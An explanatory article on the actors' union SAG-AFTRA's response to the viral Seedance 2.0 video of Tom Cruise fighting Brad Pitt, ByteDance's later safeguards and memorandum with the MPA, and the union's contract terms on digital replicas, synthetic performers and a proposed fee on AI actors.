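# SAG-AFTRA, the Seedance 2.0 Cruise–Pitt video and the actors' union's AI contract demands

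## The video, the parties and the rules already in force

SAG-AFTRA is the union of American screen actors, broadcasters and recording artists, with about 160,000 members. About every three years, it negotiates a contract with the Hollywood studios that sets minimum pay and working conditions for films, scripted television and streaming. A new round of talks opened in February 2026, the same week a realistic AI video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread online. A filmmaker made the video with Seedance 2.0, a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The union publicly condemned Seedance 2.0 while bargaining privately with the studios over their own use of AI. The talks ended on 2 May 2026 with a four-year contract that limits AI performers but imposes no fee on their use.

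### The week of 9 February 2026

SAG-AFTRA began bargaining on Monday 9 February with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the studios and streaming companies. The existing contract ran until 30 June, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA, Studios Extend Contract Talks Into Next Week* described the start as unusually early. These were the first talks between the two sides since the actors' strike of 2023. Both agreed to a media blackout, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported, so neither commented during the bargaining.

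Two days later Ruairi Robinson, a Dublin-born director of science fiction, posted a 15-second clip on X. (The post is dated 11 February, but some reports give the 10th, probably because of time zones.) In the clip, Cruise and Pitt trade punches high up in a ruined city, with the lighting and camera movement of an expensive action film. "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," Robinson wrote. By Thursday the clip had more than 1.2 million views, according to TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt ‘Infringing Activity’ After Viral AI Video*. Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films, replied: "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." The Star's *Viral AI video of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise shakes Hollywood* (2026) reported that Reese feared losing work and expected that one person at a computer could soon make a film that looks like a Hollywood release. Robinson was more casual,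 calling the video "a dumb joke" in The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026), which describes a version in which the two men shout at each other about the death of Jeffrey Epstein.

Aron Peterson, a software developer who has also worked in visual effects, doubted the two-line account. On Seedance's website he found green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. Kotaku (2026) reported his conclusion that someone had filmed the fight with real stunt performers and the model had supplied new faces and a background. Robinson stuck to the two-line account when he spoke to The Times a month later. Peterson's version is at least technically plausible, since Seedance 2.0 accepts video as a guide to motion, and ByteDance now advertises this technique for the next model in Dreamina's *Seedance 2.5 Green Screen Reference AI Video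 Generator*. If he is right, there is less reason for Reese's alarm, because a model that alters filmed stunt work displaces fewer people than one that generates the whole fight. The complaint about likeness would change little, since the video shows Cruise's and Pitt's faces either way.

On Thursday 12 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the major studios' trade and lobbying body, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works on a massive scale without permission. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, demanded that the company stop. On the 13th SAG-AFTRA said that it "stands with the studios" and also complained about the use of its members' voices and likenesses, in a statement printed in TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* (2026). Neither Cruise nor Pitt had commented by the 16th, according to The New Daily's *Clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting causes massive Hollywood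 backlash* (2026).

### Seedance 2.0 at release

ByteDance published its own account of the model, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), on the day of the MPA's statement. According to the company, a user could write a text prompt and add up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, from which the model would take composition, movement, camera work or sound. It returned up to 15 seconds of video, with cuts between shots and a stereo soundtrack of speech, music and effects generated together with the picture. ByteDance also reported unstable detail, trouble keeping several people consistent and some distorted audio. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives the resolution of the later international version as 480 or 720 pixels on the shorter edge, well below cinema resolution.

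ByteDance first offered the model in China, to users of its editing app Jianying (TechSpot, 2026). KrASIA's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.0* also lists it as available through Dreamina, the Doubao chatbot and the company's cloud service. Paying CapCut users in the United States got it later.

In the launch post, ByteDance required identity verification or prior legal authorization from anyone who used a real person's portrait as a reference. That condition covers pictures a user supplies, so it did not apply to Robinson if he typed two lines of text and nothing else. Most screen actors earn their living from live-action shooting, and in the technical paper, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance promised lower production costs from "replacing complex visual effects production and live-action shooting workflows".

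### Allies against ByteDance, opponents in bargaining

The MPA lobbies for copyright enforcement and the AMPTP bargains with unions, but largely the same big companies belong to both. So the union sided on Friday with the studios it had sat down to bargain with on Monday.

Studios and actors had a shared interest in opposing ByteDance. Studios own films and characters, and actors have a claim to their own faces and voices, so a video model that reproduces a famous actor in a famous role can take from both without paying either. Disney and Paramount each sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop. Unions, studios and talent agencies had already joined forces in late 2025 over OpenAI's video generator, according to The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise*.

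Disney's later deal with OpenAI shows the limits of its common interest with actors. In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license its characters for use in OpenAI's video generator, Sora. So Disney objected to unlicensed and unpaid use, but not to AI video itself. Actors also worry that studios might use the technology to hire fewer of them, which a license between two companies does nothing to prevent.

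Because SAG-AFTRA had no contract with ByteDance, its options were to condemn the company, support the studios' legal threats and ask for new laws. It could, however, bargain with the studios for contract terms that an arbitrator would enforce.

### Digital replicas and synthetics

Those terms depend on a distinction the two sides wrote into their 2023 contract. A digital replica is a digital copy of a real, identifiable performer's voice or likeness, such as the Cruise in Robinson's clip. A synthetic is an AI-generated character that passes for a human actor but is not recognizable as any real one. ByteDance's launch post includes a pair of figure skaters generated from a written description that names nobody. A producer who put characters like these in film roles that actors would otherwise have played would be using synthetics.

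SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), the text of its deal with the AMPTP, limits what counts as a synthetic performer. A character does not count if a human actor provides the voice, however artificial the body, or if a human actor has been hired to play the role. The rule also excludes monsters and other non-human characters because studios had long made those digitally.

Suppose a producer asks an AI system for a woman with one actress's eyes and another's mouth. If the features are recognizable, the producer must get consent from both actresses and bargain with each. But the contract's rule applies only if the prompt contains the performer's name *and* the facial feature. The union's guide for members, *Digital Replicas 101*, uses the wording "name or facial feature", which would cover considerably more prompts than the contract does.

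The person depicted in a digital replica, or their estate, can refuse its use or set a price. A synthetic performer has no such person behind it, so any bargaining over its use falls to the union.

### The rules won in 2023

SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days in 2023, from 14 July to 9 November, and AI was among the main disputes. The studios disliked writing contract language for a technology with no established pattern of use, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, but they eventually accepted some AI terms. SAG-AFTRA (2023) announced that members had ratified the deal by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%.

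The contract classified digital replicas by how they were made. An employment-based digital replica was one a producer made with the actor's physical participation, usually a scan, in connection with a job on a particular film or series. The producer had to give 48 hours' notice of the scan, or notice at hiring if the actor was hired less than 48 hours before it, and get consent that the actor signed or initialed separately. Time spent on the scan counted as work. The producer also needed consent to use the replica in new scenes, based on a "reasonably specific description" of the use, unless the footage stayed substantially as scripted or performed.

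A producer who used the replica had to estimate in good faith how many days the actor would have worked in person, then pay for each day at the actor's daily rate or the contract minimum, whichever was higher. The contract gives the example of an actor hired for one day in a part that would once have required a weekly engagement, with a replica performing the rest. Residuals, the payments actors receive when a production is shown again or in new markets, were due as if the actor had performed the scenes. However, the producer owed nothing more if the actor's existing fee would have covered the extra days, or if the actor worked under Schedule F, the terms for performers with large guaranteed fees (at least $65,000 for a cinema film at the time, and $80,000 under later contracts).

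To use the same replica in a different film, the producer had to get new consent and bargain separately for pay of at least the day rate. The producer could not get that consent when first hiring the actor, except for identified projects such as the parts of a trilogy.

An independently created digital replica is one that a producer uses but did not create through the performer's employment on that production. If a studio had put the Cruise replica from Robinson's video into a film as a character, without hiring Cruise for the part, the contract would have required it to get his written consent and bargain with him. The contract set no minimum price, and it did not require consent for uses that the First Amendment protects, including satire, parody and biographical work.

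The contract had separate replica rules for background actors, or extras. Producers could not use replicas of extras to fill the positions reserved for union members (up to 85 a day on a cinema film) or to avoid hiring the person they had scanned. If a producer used an extra's replica in a principal role, the producer owed the extra a principal performer's minimum pay for the days involved.

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) told members that, despite their right to consent, a producer could refuse to hire an actor who would not be scanned. The union argued that producers had already been making scans a condition of employment, less openly, and that actors would now know before they took the job. That notice is a gain, but it helps stars most, because they can strike out the clause and keep the part. An actor hired by the day may have to choose between the scan and the job, and the producer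 could also obtain consent for using the replica in that same film through the employment contract. The ban on collecting consent for other films at hiring did more for such an actor, because it kept the producer from using one day's work to pressure the actor into consenting to all later uses.

The rule on synthetics required much less of producers. A producer that used one in place of a performer it would otherwise have hired had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" left open a bargain in which the producer paid nothing. The union had no veto, although SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* includes a question about who gets paid "if the union grants consent". In April 2024, SAG-AFTRA said in *A.I. Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replicas* that it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetics, so the clause dealt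 with a problem that both sides expected but did not yet have.

If a studio broke the rules on replicas or synthetics, the union could go to arbitration, but the arbitrator could only award money and could not order the studio to remove a replica from a finished film. The producers agreed only to meet regularly about "appropriate remuneration, if any" for training AI models on actors' past performances. Some members had wanted AI banned outright. The union answered in the same FAQ that a ban had never been its goal, that federal labor law restricts what it can bargain over, and that a ban could backfire because the union has no control over companies it does not bargain with.

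In its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, SAG-AFTRA called the 2023 terms "an important starting point," and the contract committed both sides to begin negotiating on generative AI again six months before it expired. When they met in February 2026, a producer who had an actor's replica do five extra days of work generally owed that actor five days' pay. A producer who used a synthetic performer in the same part had to notify the union and negotiate with it, but the contract set no starting figure.

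## The union's case against Seedance 2.0

### The statement of 13 February

An unnamed SAG-AFTRA spokesperson gave a five-sentence statement on Seedance 2.0, which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos* printed in full. The union claimed that the model enabled infringement, including of members' voices and likenesses, that this hurt performers' ability to earn a living, and that ByteDance had ignored consent and acted irresponsibly.

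The union's first claim, of "blatant infringement", is really the studios' claim. Infringement ordinarily means the breach of a copyright or similar exclusive right, and the copyrights in Hollywood films mostly belong to the companies that make them. Some reports paraphrase this as "blatant violation", which loses the legal meaning. The union also described the infringement as "enabled by" the model, which leaves room for the users who typed the prompts to share the blame. Charles Rivkin of the MPA had been blunter the day before and blamed the service itself.

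Plenty of evidence supported the second claim, about voices and likenesses. Robinson's first clip used Cruise's and Pitt's faces. His follow-up, in which the two men argue about Jeffrey Epstein, also imitated their voices, and it had more than 3 million views when Entertainment Weekly published *Viral AI video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt*. Other clips showed Will Smith, Elijah Wood as Frodo and, according to Information Age's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood*, Bryan Cranston as Walter White from *Breaking Bad*. Another showed the union's president, Sean Astin, as Samwise Gamgee in *The Lord of the Rings*, speaking a line he never spoke, as Ars Technica reported in *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”*. That clip is no longer on X.

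The union gave no figures for its third claim, that the tool "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood", and did not explain how the damage would happen. A company that can get a free imitation of Cruise might not pay for the real one, but that mainly threatens people famous enough to imitate. TechRadar pointed to a wider danger, since the model also imitated sets, locations and fight choreography, which are handled by people whom unions usually protect. The union instead tied the lost income to the use of members' likenesses, though few users would think to request the likenesses of most members. Even if ByteDance blocked every real face, the model could still generate convincing actors who do not exist.

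The union's fourth and broadest claim was that Seedance 2.0 disregarded "law, ethics, industry standards and basic principles of consent". It did not identify a law, and by industry standards it presumably meant terms like those in its 2023 contract. It then called responsibility "nonexistent here". This overstated the case, because ByteDance had at least set conditions for portraits that users supplied. Those conditions did not keep famous faces out of the results, so Rivkin's complaint that the service lacked "meaningful safeguards" was easier to defend.

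The union named the company and the model but not Cruise, Pitt or Robinson. It therefore avoided speaking for two stars who had said nothing, or confronting a filmmaker over a 15-second joke. Unlike Rivkin, it made no specific demand. It also did not threaten to sue or address what footage ByteDance had used to train the model.

The union also did not mention its talks with the studios. It gave up little by openly siding with them, since nothing in its five-sentence statement limited what it could demand from them in private. The studios gave up nothing either. The union could have added that the same principles of consent applied to Hollywood's own use of AI, but did not.

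### The argument from consent

Consent is the union's best argument, though it came last in its list of what ByteDance had disregarded. Sean Astin made the case at length to a House subcommittee on 30 June 2026, in *Testimony of Sean Astin*. Members had elected him president the previous September, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Sean Astin* (2026), and he had sat on the committee that negotiated the 2023 contract.

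Astin began by telling the subcommittee that performers make their living granting employers the use of their voices and likenesses. Employers will pay for that permission only if actors can refuse it. Anyone with a tool that produces a convincing Tom Cruise can do without his permission, so Cruise loses the power to refuse, even if the video makes no money and he loses no part because of it. On this argument, the union does not have to prove that AI video has taken anyone's job.

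Astin also argued that the harm comes too quickly to undo. A performer can wake up to find a fake of themselves on their phone, and every casting director and producer can see it too. Viewers have no duty to check whether it is real and, in his words, "just keep scrolling". He said this applies to unknown actors as much as to stars, and also to people outside the business, such as a teenager humiliated by a fabricated image.

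If he is correct, a right to have fakes taken down afterward is not enough. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, had given another reason in October 2025, when he told NPR that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material (Michigan Public, 2025). The union therefore wants an opt-in rule, under which a tool may not depict a person who has not agreed. Under an opt-out rule, the tool may depict anyone who has not objected, so the person depicted has to search for fakes and complain.

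Satire is the hardest case for the union. If famous people could veto every depiction of themselves, they could also veto mockery, and Robinson called his video a joke. A comedian who impersonates Tom Cruise on stage does not ask him first, and SAG-AFTRA's own 2023 contract let producers use replicas for satire without consent.

Astin did not discuss satire in his testimony, but his argument that "reality should remain verifiable" suggests a reply. Audiences can tell an impression from the real person, but they may not be able to tell a good AI video from real footage. This reply is strong when someone posts a fake confession without a label, but weaker against Robinson, who wrote in the post itself that he had used Seedance. Against a labeled joke, the union is left with the commercial argument that Cruise sells the use of his face, and it is hard to believe that 15 seconds of free video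 lost him a sale.

### Why the union spoke of likeness and the studios of copyright

The MPA complained in its cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance about "copies of characters from MPA Member Studios' works", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for copyright owners, accused ByteDance of releasing Seedance 2.0 with "zero copyright guardrails" and cited the almost 11.6 million Americans who work in the creative economy.

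Copyright covers works such as films and scripts, and can cover the characters in them, but it does not cover a human face. An actor hired for a film normally owns no share of its copyright, so they usually have no copyright claim if someone copies their scene. The actor may instead have a right of publicity, a legal right to control the commercial use of one's name, voice and likeness, which in the United States comes mostly from state law. In the Samwise clip, the owners of the film rights could object to the use of the character, while Astin could object only to the use of his face and voice.

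Robinson's clip is an awkward example for the studios because Cruise and Pitt appear in it as themselves. Starring in Paramount's *Mission: Impossible* films does not give the studio ownership of Cruise's face, although RADII's *AI Gone Wild* connected both actors to the studios through their franchises and described Cruise as practically identical with *Mission: Impossible*. ByteDance may have copied studio films to train the model, but that would be a separate complaint. Judged only by what appears on screen, the video that provoked the MPA's first protest illustrates the actors' grievance better than the studios'.

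Astin told the subcommittee that performers trade in their image and likeness, "but in the wild, we do not own them". He asked Congress to give every American a property right in their own voice and likeness. On the day of the union's statement, the Human Artistry Campaign, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, called unauthorized deepfakes and voice clones a violation of "personal autonomy".

The objections based on property and autonomy lead to the same verdict on Seedance but could lead to different ones later. If a likeness is property, an actor can sell it. An actor with a good agent would gain from owning a likeness that companies want to license, but one who badly needs the work might sign it away. The autonomy objection would give more reason to restrict such a sale.

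### What members and officers said afterward

Cruise and Pitt's silence in the days after the clip appeared does not weaken the union's complaint, because saying nothing does not count as agreement under an opt-in rule.

In January 2026, before Seedance 2.0 came out, Astin told TechRadar that realistic tools open to the public could "pose an existential threat to our organization". In the weeks after the statement, the union's officers talked more about remedies than about ByteDance. On 26 March, Crabtree-Ireland told a workers' summit in Washington that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He had an interest in saying so because his union was negotiating a contract at the time, but he had a point, since the union could already enforce its 2023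 rules on digital replicas against the studios.

The union turned to Congress to deal with companies outside the contract, such as ByteDance. By 16 June, more than 16,000 people had signed its open letter supporting the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorized deepfakes, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (2026). "Unchecked AI can ruin lives," Astin said in support of the bill. He did not mention ByteDance or Seedance when he testified two weeks later.

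### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

Four months before the Cruise–Pitt video, the union had faced a similar problem with OpenAI, an American company, and settled it within weeks. OpenAI released Sora 2 to invited users on 30 September 2025. Its policy barred the use of a real person's voice and likeness unless that person opted in, but copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their characters or other material used.

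The union attacked the copyright rule first. In a memo to members, Astin and Crabtree-Ireland wrote that Sora 2's opt-out model "threatens the economic foundation of our entire industry", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2’s ‘Opt-Out’ Copyright Model*. So SAG-AFTRA was defending copyrights that mostly belong to the studios well before it sided with them against ByteDance.

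The rule on likeness was what the union wanted, but it did not stop users from generating videos of Cranston, who had not opted in. One showed him taking a selfie with Michael Jackson. Cranston alerted the union. Talent agencies were also pressing OpenAI. United Talent Agency called the use of its clients' likenesses without consent, credit or payment "exploitation, not innovation", MPR News (2025) reported.

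On 20 October OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA, Cranston, United Talent Agency, Creative Artists Agency and the Association of Talent Agents issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reprinted. They agreed that Sora 2 had generated Cranston's voice and likeness "without consent or compensation". OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails, the technical limits on what a model can produce. The union called this an apology, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. OpenAI also confirmed that everyone, including performers, could decide whether and how users simulated them, and it joined the union and the agencies in backing the NO FAKES Act.

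Cranston thanked the company, and Astin called the outcome "a positive resolution", but it was modest. OpenAI gave no specifics about how it would change the app, as The Verge noted in *Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA say OpenAI is taking their deepfake concerns seriously*, so outsiders could not easily check whether it had done enough. OpenAI's policy for Sora would also last only as long as the app. By the following spring, OpenAI was preparing to shut Sora down, just as ByteDance was opening Seedance 2.0 to more users, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

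The union had a harder task with ByteDance than with OpenAI. OpenAI had promised from the start that it would use people's likenesses only if they opted in, so the union only had to ask it to keep that promise. ByteDance had made a narrower promise, about portraits that users supply. OpenAI also wanted Hollywood's cooperation, and two months after the Cranston statement it had a license for Disney's characters. TechRadar doubted that American organizations could do much to influence a Chinese company.

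That doubt now looks too strong. On the Monday after the union's statement, ByteDance told Information Age that it was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorized use of intellectual property and likeness. The company evidently cared about the American market, where it wanted to sell the model through CapCut. It also negotiated with Hollywood, signing a memorandum with the MPA in August 2026 on how its video and image models may draw on existing films and television, as TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (2026) reported. But the MPA could threaten ByteDance with copyright claims on behalf of the major studios, while the union's members had to rely mainly on differing state laws.

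## ByteDance's answer and its agreement with the studios

### The February statement and the restrictions that followed

ByteDance answered its critics on Sunday 15 February, two days after the union's statement. The company said it respected intellectual property rights and had "heard the concerns regarding Seedance 2.0", the Associated Press (2026) reported. It promised stronger safeguards against "the unauthorized use of intellectual property and likeness by users".

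ByteDance acknowledged the actors' complaint as well as the studios' by listing likeness separately. But it blamed the misuse on its users and neither apologized nor admitted infringement. OpenAI, by contrast, had expressed regret in the Cranston dispute.

ByteDance did not explain what it would change, the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) noted. It had already said it had paused uploads of real people's pictures. After the studios sent legal letters, it reportedly suspended the model's global rollout, according to Chen (2026) in *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*. When Seedance 2.0 reached CapCut, the app blocked input images containing real faces or copyrighted characters, and the model put an invisible watermark in its videos, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

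These restrictions leave several gaps. The image block, like ByteDance's launch rule on portraits, does not stop a user from typing an actor's name. ByteDance may also filter prompts, but the description of the CapCut version does not mention this or any limit on imitating voices. The watermark could help a platform or an investigator identify a fake, but someone scrolling on a phone would not see it. Customers could also reach the model through ByteDance's cloud services and outside companies such as Higgsfield.ai, and the description mentions the image block only for CapCut.

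There is little evidence on how well the safeguards work. Axios reported that in a letter of 20 February, five days after ByteDance's promise, the MPA said it was still finding infringing videos on social media. The letter is a poor test of the safeguards because users could have made some of those videos before ByteDance changed anything, and the MPA was a party to the dispute. The MPA was also looking mainly for the studios' characters, so its findings are of little use in judging whether the safeguards block actors' faces.

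### The case for the tool

Robinson hardly defended Seedance. After mentioning his two-line prompt, he addressed people who were declaring Hollywood "cooked", meaning finished. If they were right, he wrote, "maybe the hollywood is cooked guys are cooked too idk". PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reproduces the post in full. He seems to have been teasing AI enthusiasts by suggesting that if two lines of text can replace a film crew, nobody needs an expert in writing prompts either. He comes across as a director trying out a new tool, with no cause to promote.

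The best argument for Seedance is its low price. Higgsfield.ai charged $0.30 per second of 720p video with sound, so a 15-second clip cost $4.50. Even if a director needed 100 attempts to get a usable clip, the total would be $450, far less than a day's shooting with stunt performers and a crew. A filmmaker without a studio's money might otherwise have to leave the scene out, in which case generating it takes no work from anyone. The quality was also high for the time. AFP quoted a Swiss consultancy, CTOL Digital Solutions, which ranked the model above OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 "in practical testing".

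One user posted a shot from the racing film *F1* beside a near-exact copy from Seedance and said the model had reproduced the film's most expensive shot for nine cents. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch repeated the figure in a March letter urging ByteDance to shut the model down (Office of Senator Blackburn, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*). Even at Higgsfield's cheaper rate of $0.24 a second, for a faster version of the model, nine cents would buy less than half a second of video, though the user may have paid less elsewhere. Copying a shot that a film crew has already designed, staged and filmed is also much easier than inventing one, so the comparison is better evidence of how cheap imitation has become than of what original filmmaking costs.

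The argument that AI makes production cheaper also does not depend on using anyone's real face. An independent director who wants a fight in a ruined city can have two invented men throw the punches, and would lose little if ByteDance blocked every image of Cruise. Cheaper production therefore does not justify the unauthorized likenesses that the union condemned in February. It does support using synthetic performers, which actors have a separate reason to fear, since much of the saving comes from not hiring people.

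ByteDance defended itself by blaming users. The user chooses the subject, writes the prompt and posts the result. Companies that make cameras and editing software are not normally held responsible for everything their customers do, and general-purpose tools would be hard to sell if they were.

This argument is fairly persuasive when a user uploads a photograph of an actor, but much less so when the user only types a name, because the model then supplies the face, which it can do only because of how ByteDance trained it. Blame for Robinson's clip therefore depends partly on the disputed question of whether it began as stunt footage, because whoever supplied such footage contributed much more than a prompt. Either way, a company that promises to prevent misuse accepts that it has some control over what its users produce.

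### The studios' letters

Disney, Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures all sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters. By then users had made new endings for *Game of Thrones* and a fight between Superman and the Marvel villain Thanos. Davies reported in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'* that Disney accused ByteDance of a "virtual smash-and-grab" and Warner Bros. called the use of its material in training "a deliberate design choice". Convergence Now's *Hollywood, Unions Move Against ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0* reported that Netflix described Seedance as a high-speed piracy engine.

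The MPA's letter of 20 February was its first to a major AI company. In it, the MPA told ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, that the studios needed "far more than general statements", and gave the company a week to confirm in writing what it had done.

The MPA also rejected the idea that users were the infringers. As Davies reported, it accused ByteDance itself of training the model on the studios' works without consent, releasing it without guardrails, and reproducing and distributing the results. The training accusation is the hardest for ByteDance to shift to its users, because it trained the model before any of them typed a prompt. Blocking every copyrighted character with a filter would not address that accusation either.

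### The memorandum of 17 August 2026

Six months later, the two sides announced a memorandum of understanding, a document that records the parties' intentions and is often not legally enforceable. The memorandum covers Seedance and Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), which closely follows the joint announcement, lists the services that offer the models as CapCut, Dreamina, TikTok and the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States, "among others". It is unclear whether that phrase includes companies like Higgsfield that sell access to the models.

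The announcement calls the memorandum "a shared framework to maintain strong guardrails". The word "maintain" suggests that ByteDance had already made the main changes. The two sides said that the latest versions, Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, protect intellectual property better, and that the memorandum "formalizes meaningful progress in recent months". They also promised to keep working together worldwide as the technology changes.

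Neither side said publicly what the guardrails were, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA*, and TheWrap also found that they had not readily shared details. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that an MPA web page on "responsible innovation" describes how ByteDance took the MPA's feedback and added safeguards, but the article does not name any of them.

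ByteDance has a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, since users who knew exactly what a filter looked for could more easily get around it. But it could publish how often its filters fail without revealing how they work, and the announcement includes no such figures. As The Next Web pointed out, outsiders cannot assess guardrails they know nothing about, and ByteDance could quietly loosen them.

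The agreement also seems to leave the dispute over training unresolved. The Next Web interpreted it as addressing the complaint about what the models produce much more than the complaint about what ByteDance trained them on. It called the agreement voluntary and noted that it was not a license, so the studios were not obviously being paid for films that ByteDance may already have used. The announcement does not specify whether the studios gave up any legal claims.

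Even so, the studios had practical reasons to accept. American courts cannot easily enforce rulings against a company with its headquarters abroad, and a lawsuit could have taken years while ByteDance kept releasing new models. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the launch post for Seedance 2.5, shows how quickly the company was developing the product. On 31 July, less than six months after the previous version, ByteDance doubled the maximum clip length to 30 seconds and let users extend a video repeatedly until it ran for several minutes. Users could supply 30 images, ten video clips and ten audio clips as references, more than three times as many as before. ByteDance recommended the editing tools for professional work in film and advertising. The post's list of the model's main improvements does not include the new protections, which the MPA praised 17 days later.

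### Whether the agreement protects actors

Judging by what the two sides have published, the memorandum protects the studios' copyrights but does nothing specific for actors. The announcement refers to intellectual property and creative content, but not to likenesses, voices or performers. Charles Rivkin of the MPA said the agreement showed that "copyright is a cornerstone of the film and television industry". *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, mentions celebrity likenesses only among the complaints that Disney and other studios made in February.

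The August announcement mentioned intellectual property but not likeness. Lawyers sometimes use "intellectual property" to include a person's likeness, but ByteDance evidently regarded them as separate, since in February it promised to protect "intellectual property and likeness". The full text of the memorandum could still contain a clause on likeness, but ByteDance would have had little reason to keep quiet about an agreement to protect actors.

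Some of the coverage blurred the difference between actors and the studios' intellectual property. Social Media Today, for example, wrote that the MPA had wanted to stop the unauthorized use of "actors and other studio-owned IP".

Actors may still benefit indirectly. A filter that recognizes Samwise Gamgee would probably have stopped the fake clip of Sean Astin. Robinson's clip contains no such character, so ByteDance would need to recognize Cruise's and Pitt's faces or names to block it. CapCut's ban on uploaded faces partly addresses this, but ByteDance introduced it before the memorandum, and the announcement doesn't commit the company to keeping it.

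SAG-AFTRA was not a party to the agreement. Neither the MPA nor ByteDance mentioned consulting the union, and the reports by TheWrap, PetaPixel and Reuters include no comment from it. By contrast, the union had joined the statement that settled the Cranston dispute. The MPA represents studios and had no duty to bargain for actors, although the union had publicly sided with it in February.

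## The proposed fee on AI performers: the union's case and the studios' case

The union and the studios agreed about ByteDance, but in their own talks they had to settle how the studios could use synthetics, AI characters with no real actor behind them. Before bargaining began, SAG-AFTRA's leaders were considering a fee that would make a synthetic cost a producer as much as a human actor. The fee is nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI character.

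### Tilly Norwood

Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch actress, comedian and producer, created Tilly Norwood through her AI company Particle6 and its offshoot Xicoia. At a summit in Zurich in September 2025, she suggested that a talent agency might sign the character "in the coming months", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*. Actors including Emily Blunt, Simu Liu and Melissa Barrera objected.

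SAG-AFTRA responded on 30 September that Tilly was "not an actor" but a character made by a computer program. It complained that the program had been trained on actors' work without permission or payment, and that producers could now use the result to put actors out of work. The union also said audiences weren't interested in such content. That claim fits poorly with its worry about jobs, since producers would have little reason to use synthetic performers if audiences weren't interested in them.

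The union ended by reminding signatories, the companies bound by its contracts, that they had to give notice and bargain before using a synthetic performer. The 2023 contract required little else of a studio that wanted to cast Tilly, and it set no fee.

Van der Velden replied that Tilly "represents experimentation, not substitution", in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025). But in her pitch for Xicoia, she predicted synthetic "stars who never tire, never age", and the company planned more than 40 characters, according to Comics Beat. Those traits are selling points only in comparison with human actors. She later told TheWrap that she hadn't meant Tilly to replace anyone, but also that the character was part of projects with Hollywood directors. In March 2026, Davies noted in *SAG-AFTRA extends contract negotiations as WGA finalizes demands*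 that Tilly had yet to star in a major production.

### What the fee would have covered

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, raised the idea of a fee in January 2026 at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. He said the 2023 contract had fewer AI protections than he would have liked, and that the union was considering payments to cancel out the savings from using a synthetic performer. The A.V. Club relayed his remarks from The Hollywood Reporter. Later that month, Variety described a royalty paid into a union fund as one of the ideas "kicking around"; Slashdot's *Unable To Stop AI, SAG-AFTRA Mulls a Studio Tax On Digital Performers* (2026) reproduces the passage.

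According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA, AMPTP Look for New Labor Contract In a Radically Changed Hollywood*, the expected fee would require a production that used a synthetic performer to pay into a compensation fund whatever it would have paid a union member to play the role. Paying a fund avoids having to work out which actor would have got the part. TheWrap reported that the money could have supported the union's health plan or gone to members generally. The "Robin Hood" fund, which came out of the 2023 strike, was already a model for the second option. When a title reaches 20% of a streaming service's subscribers, the service pays a bonus, with 75% going to the title's performers and the rest to the fund, which is for film and television performers as a whole.

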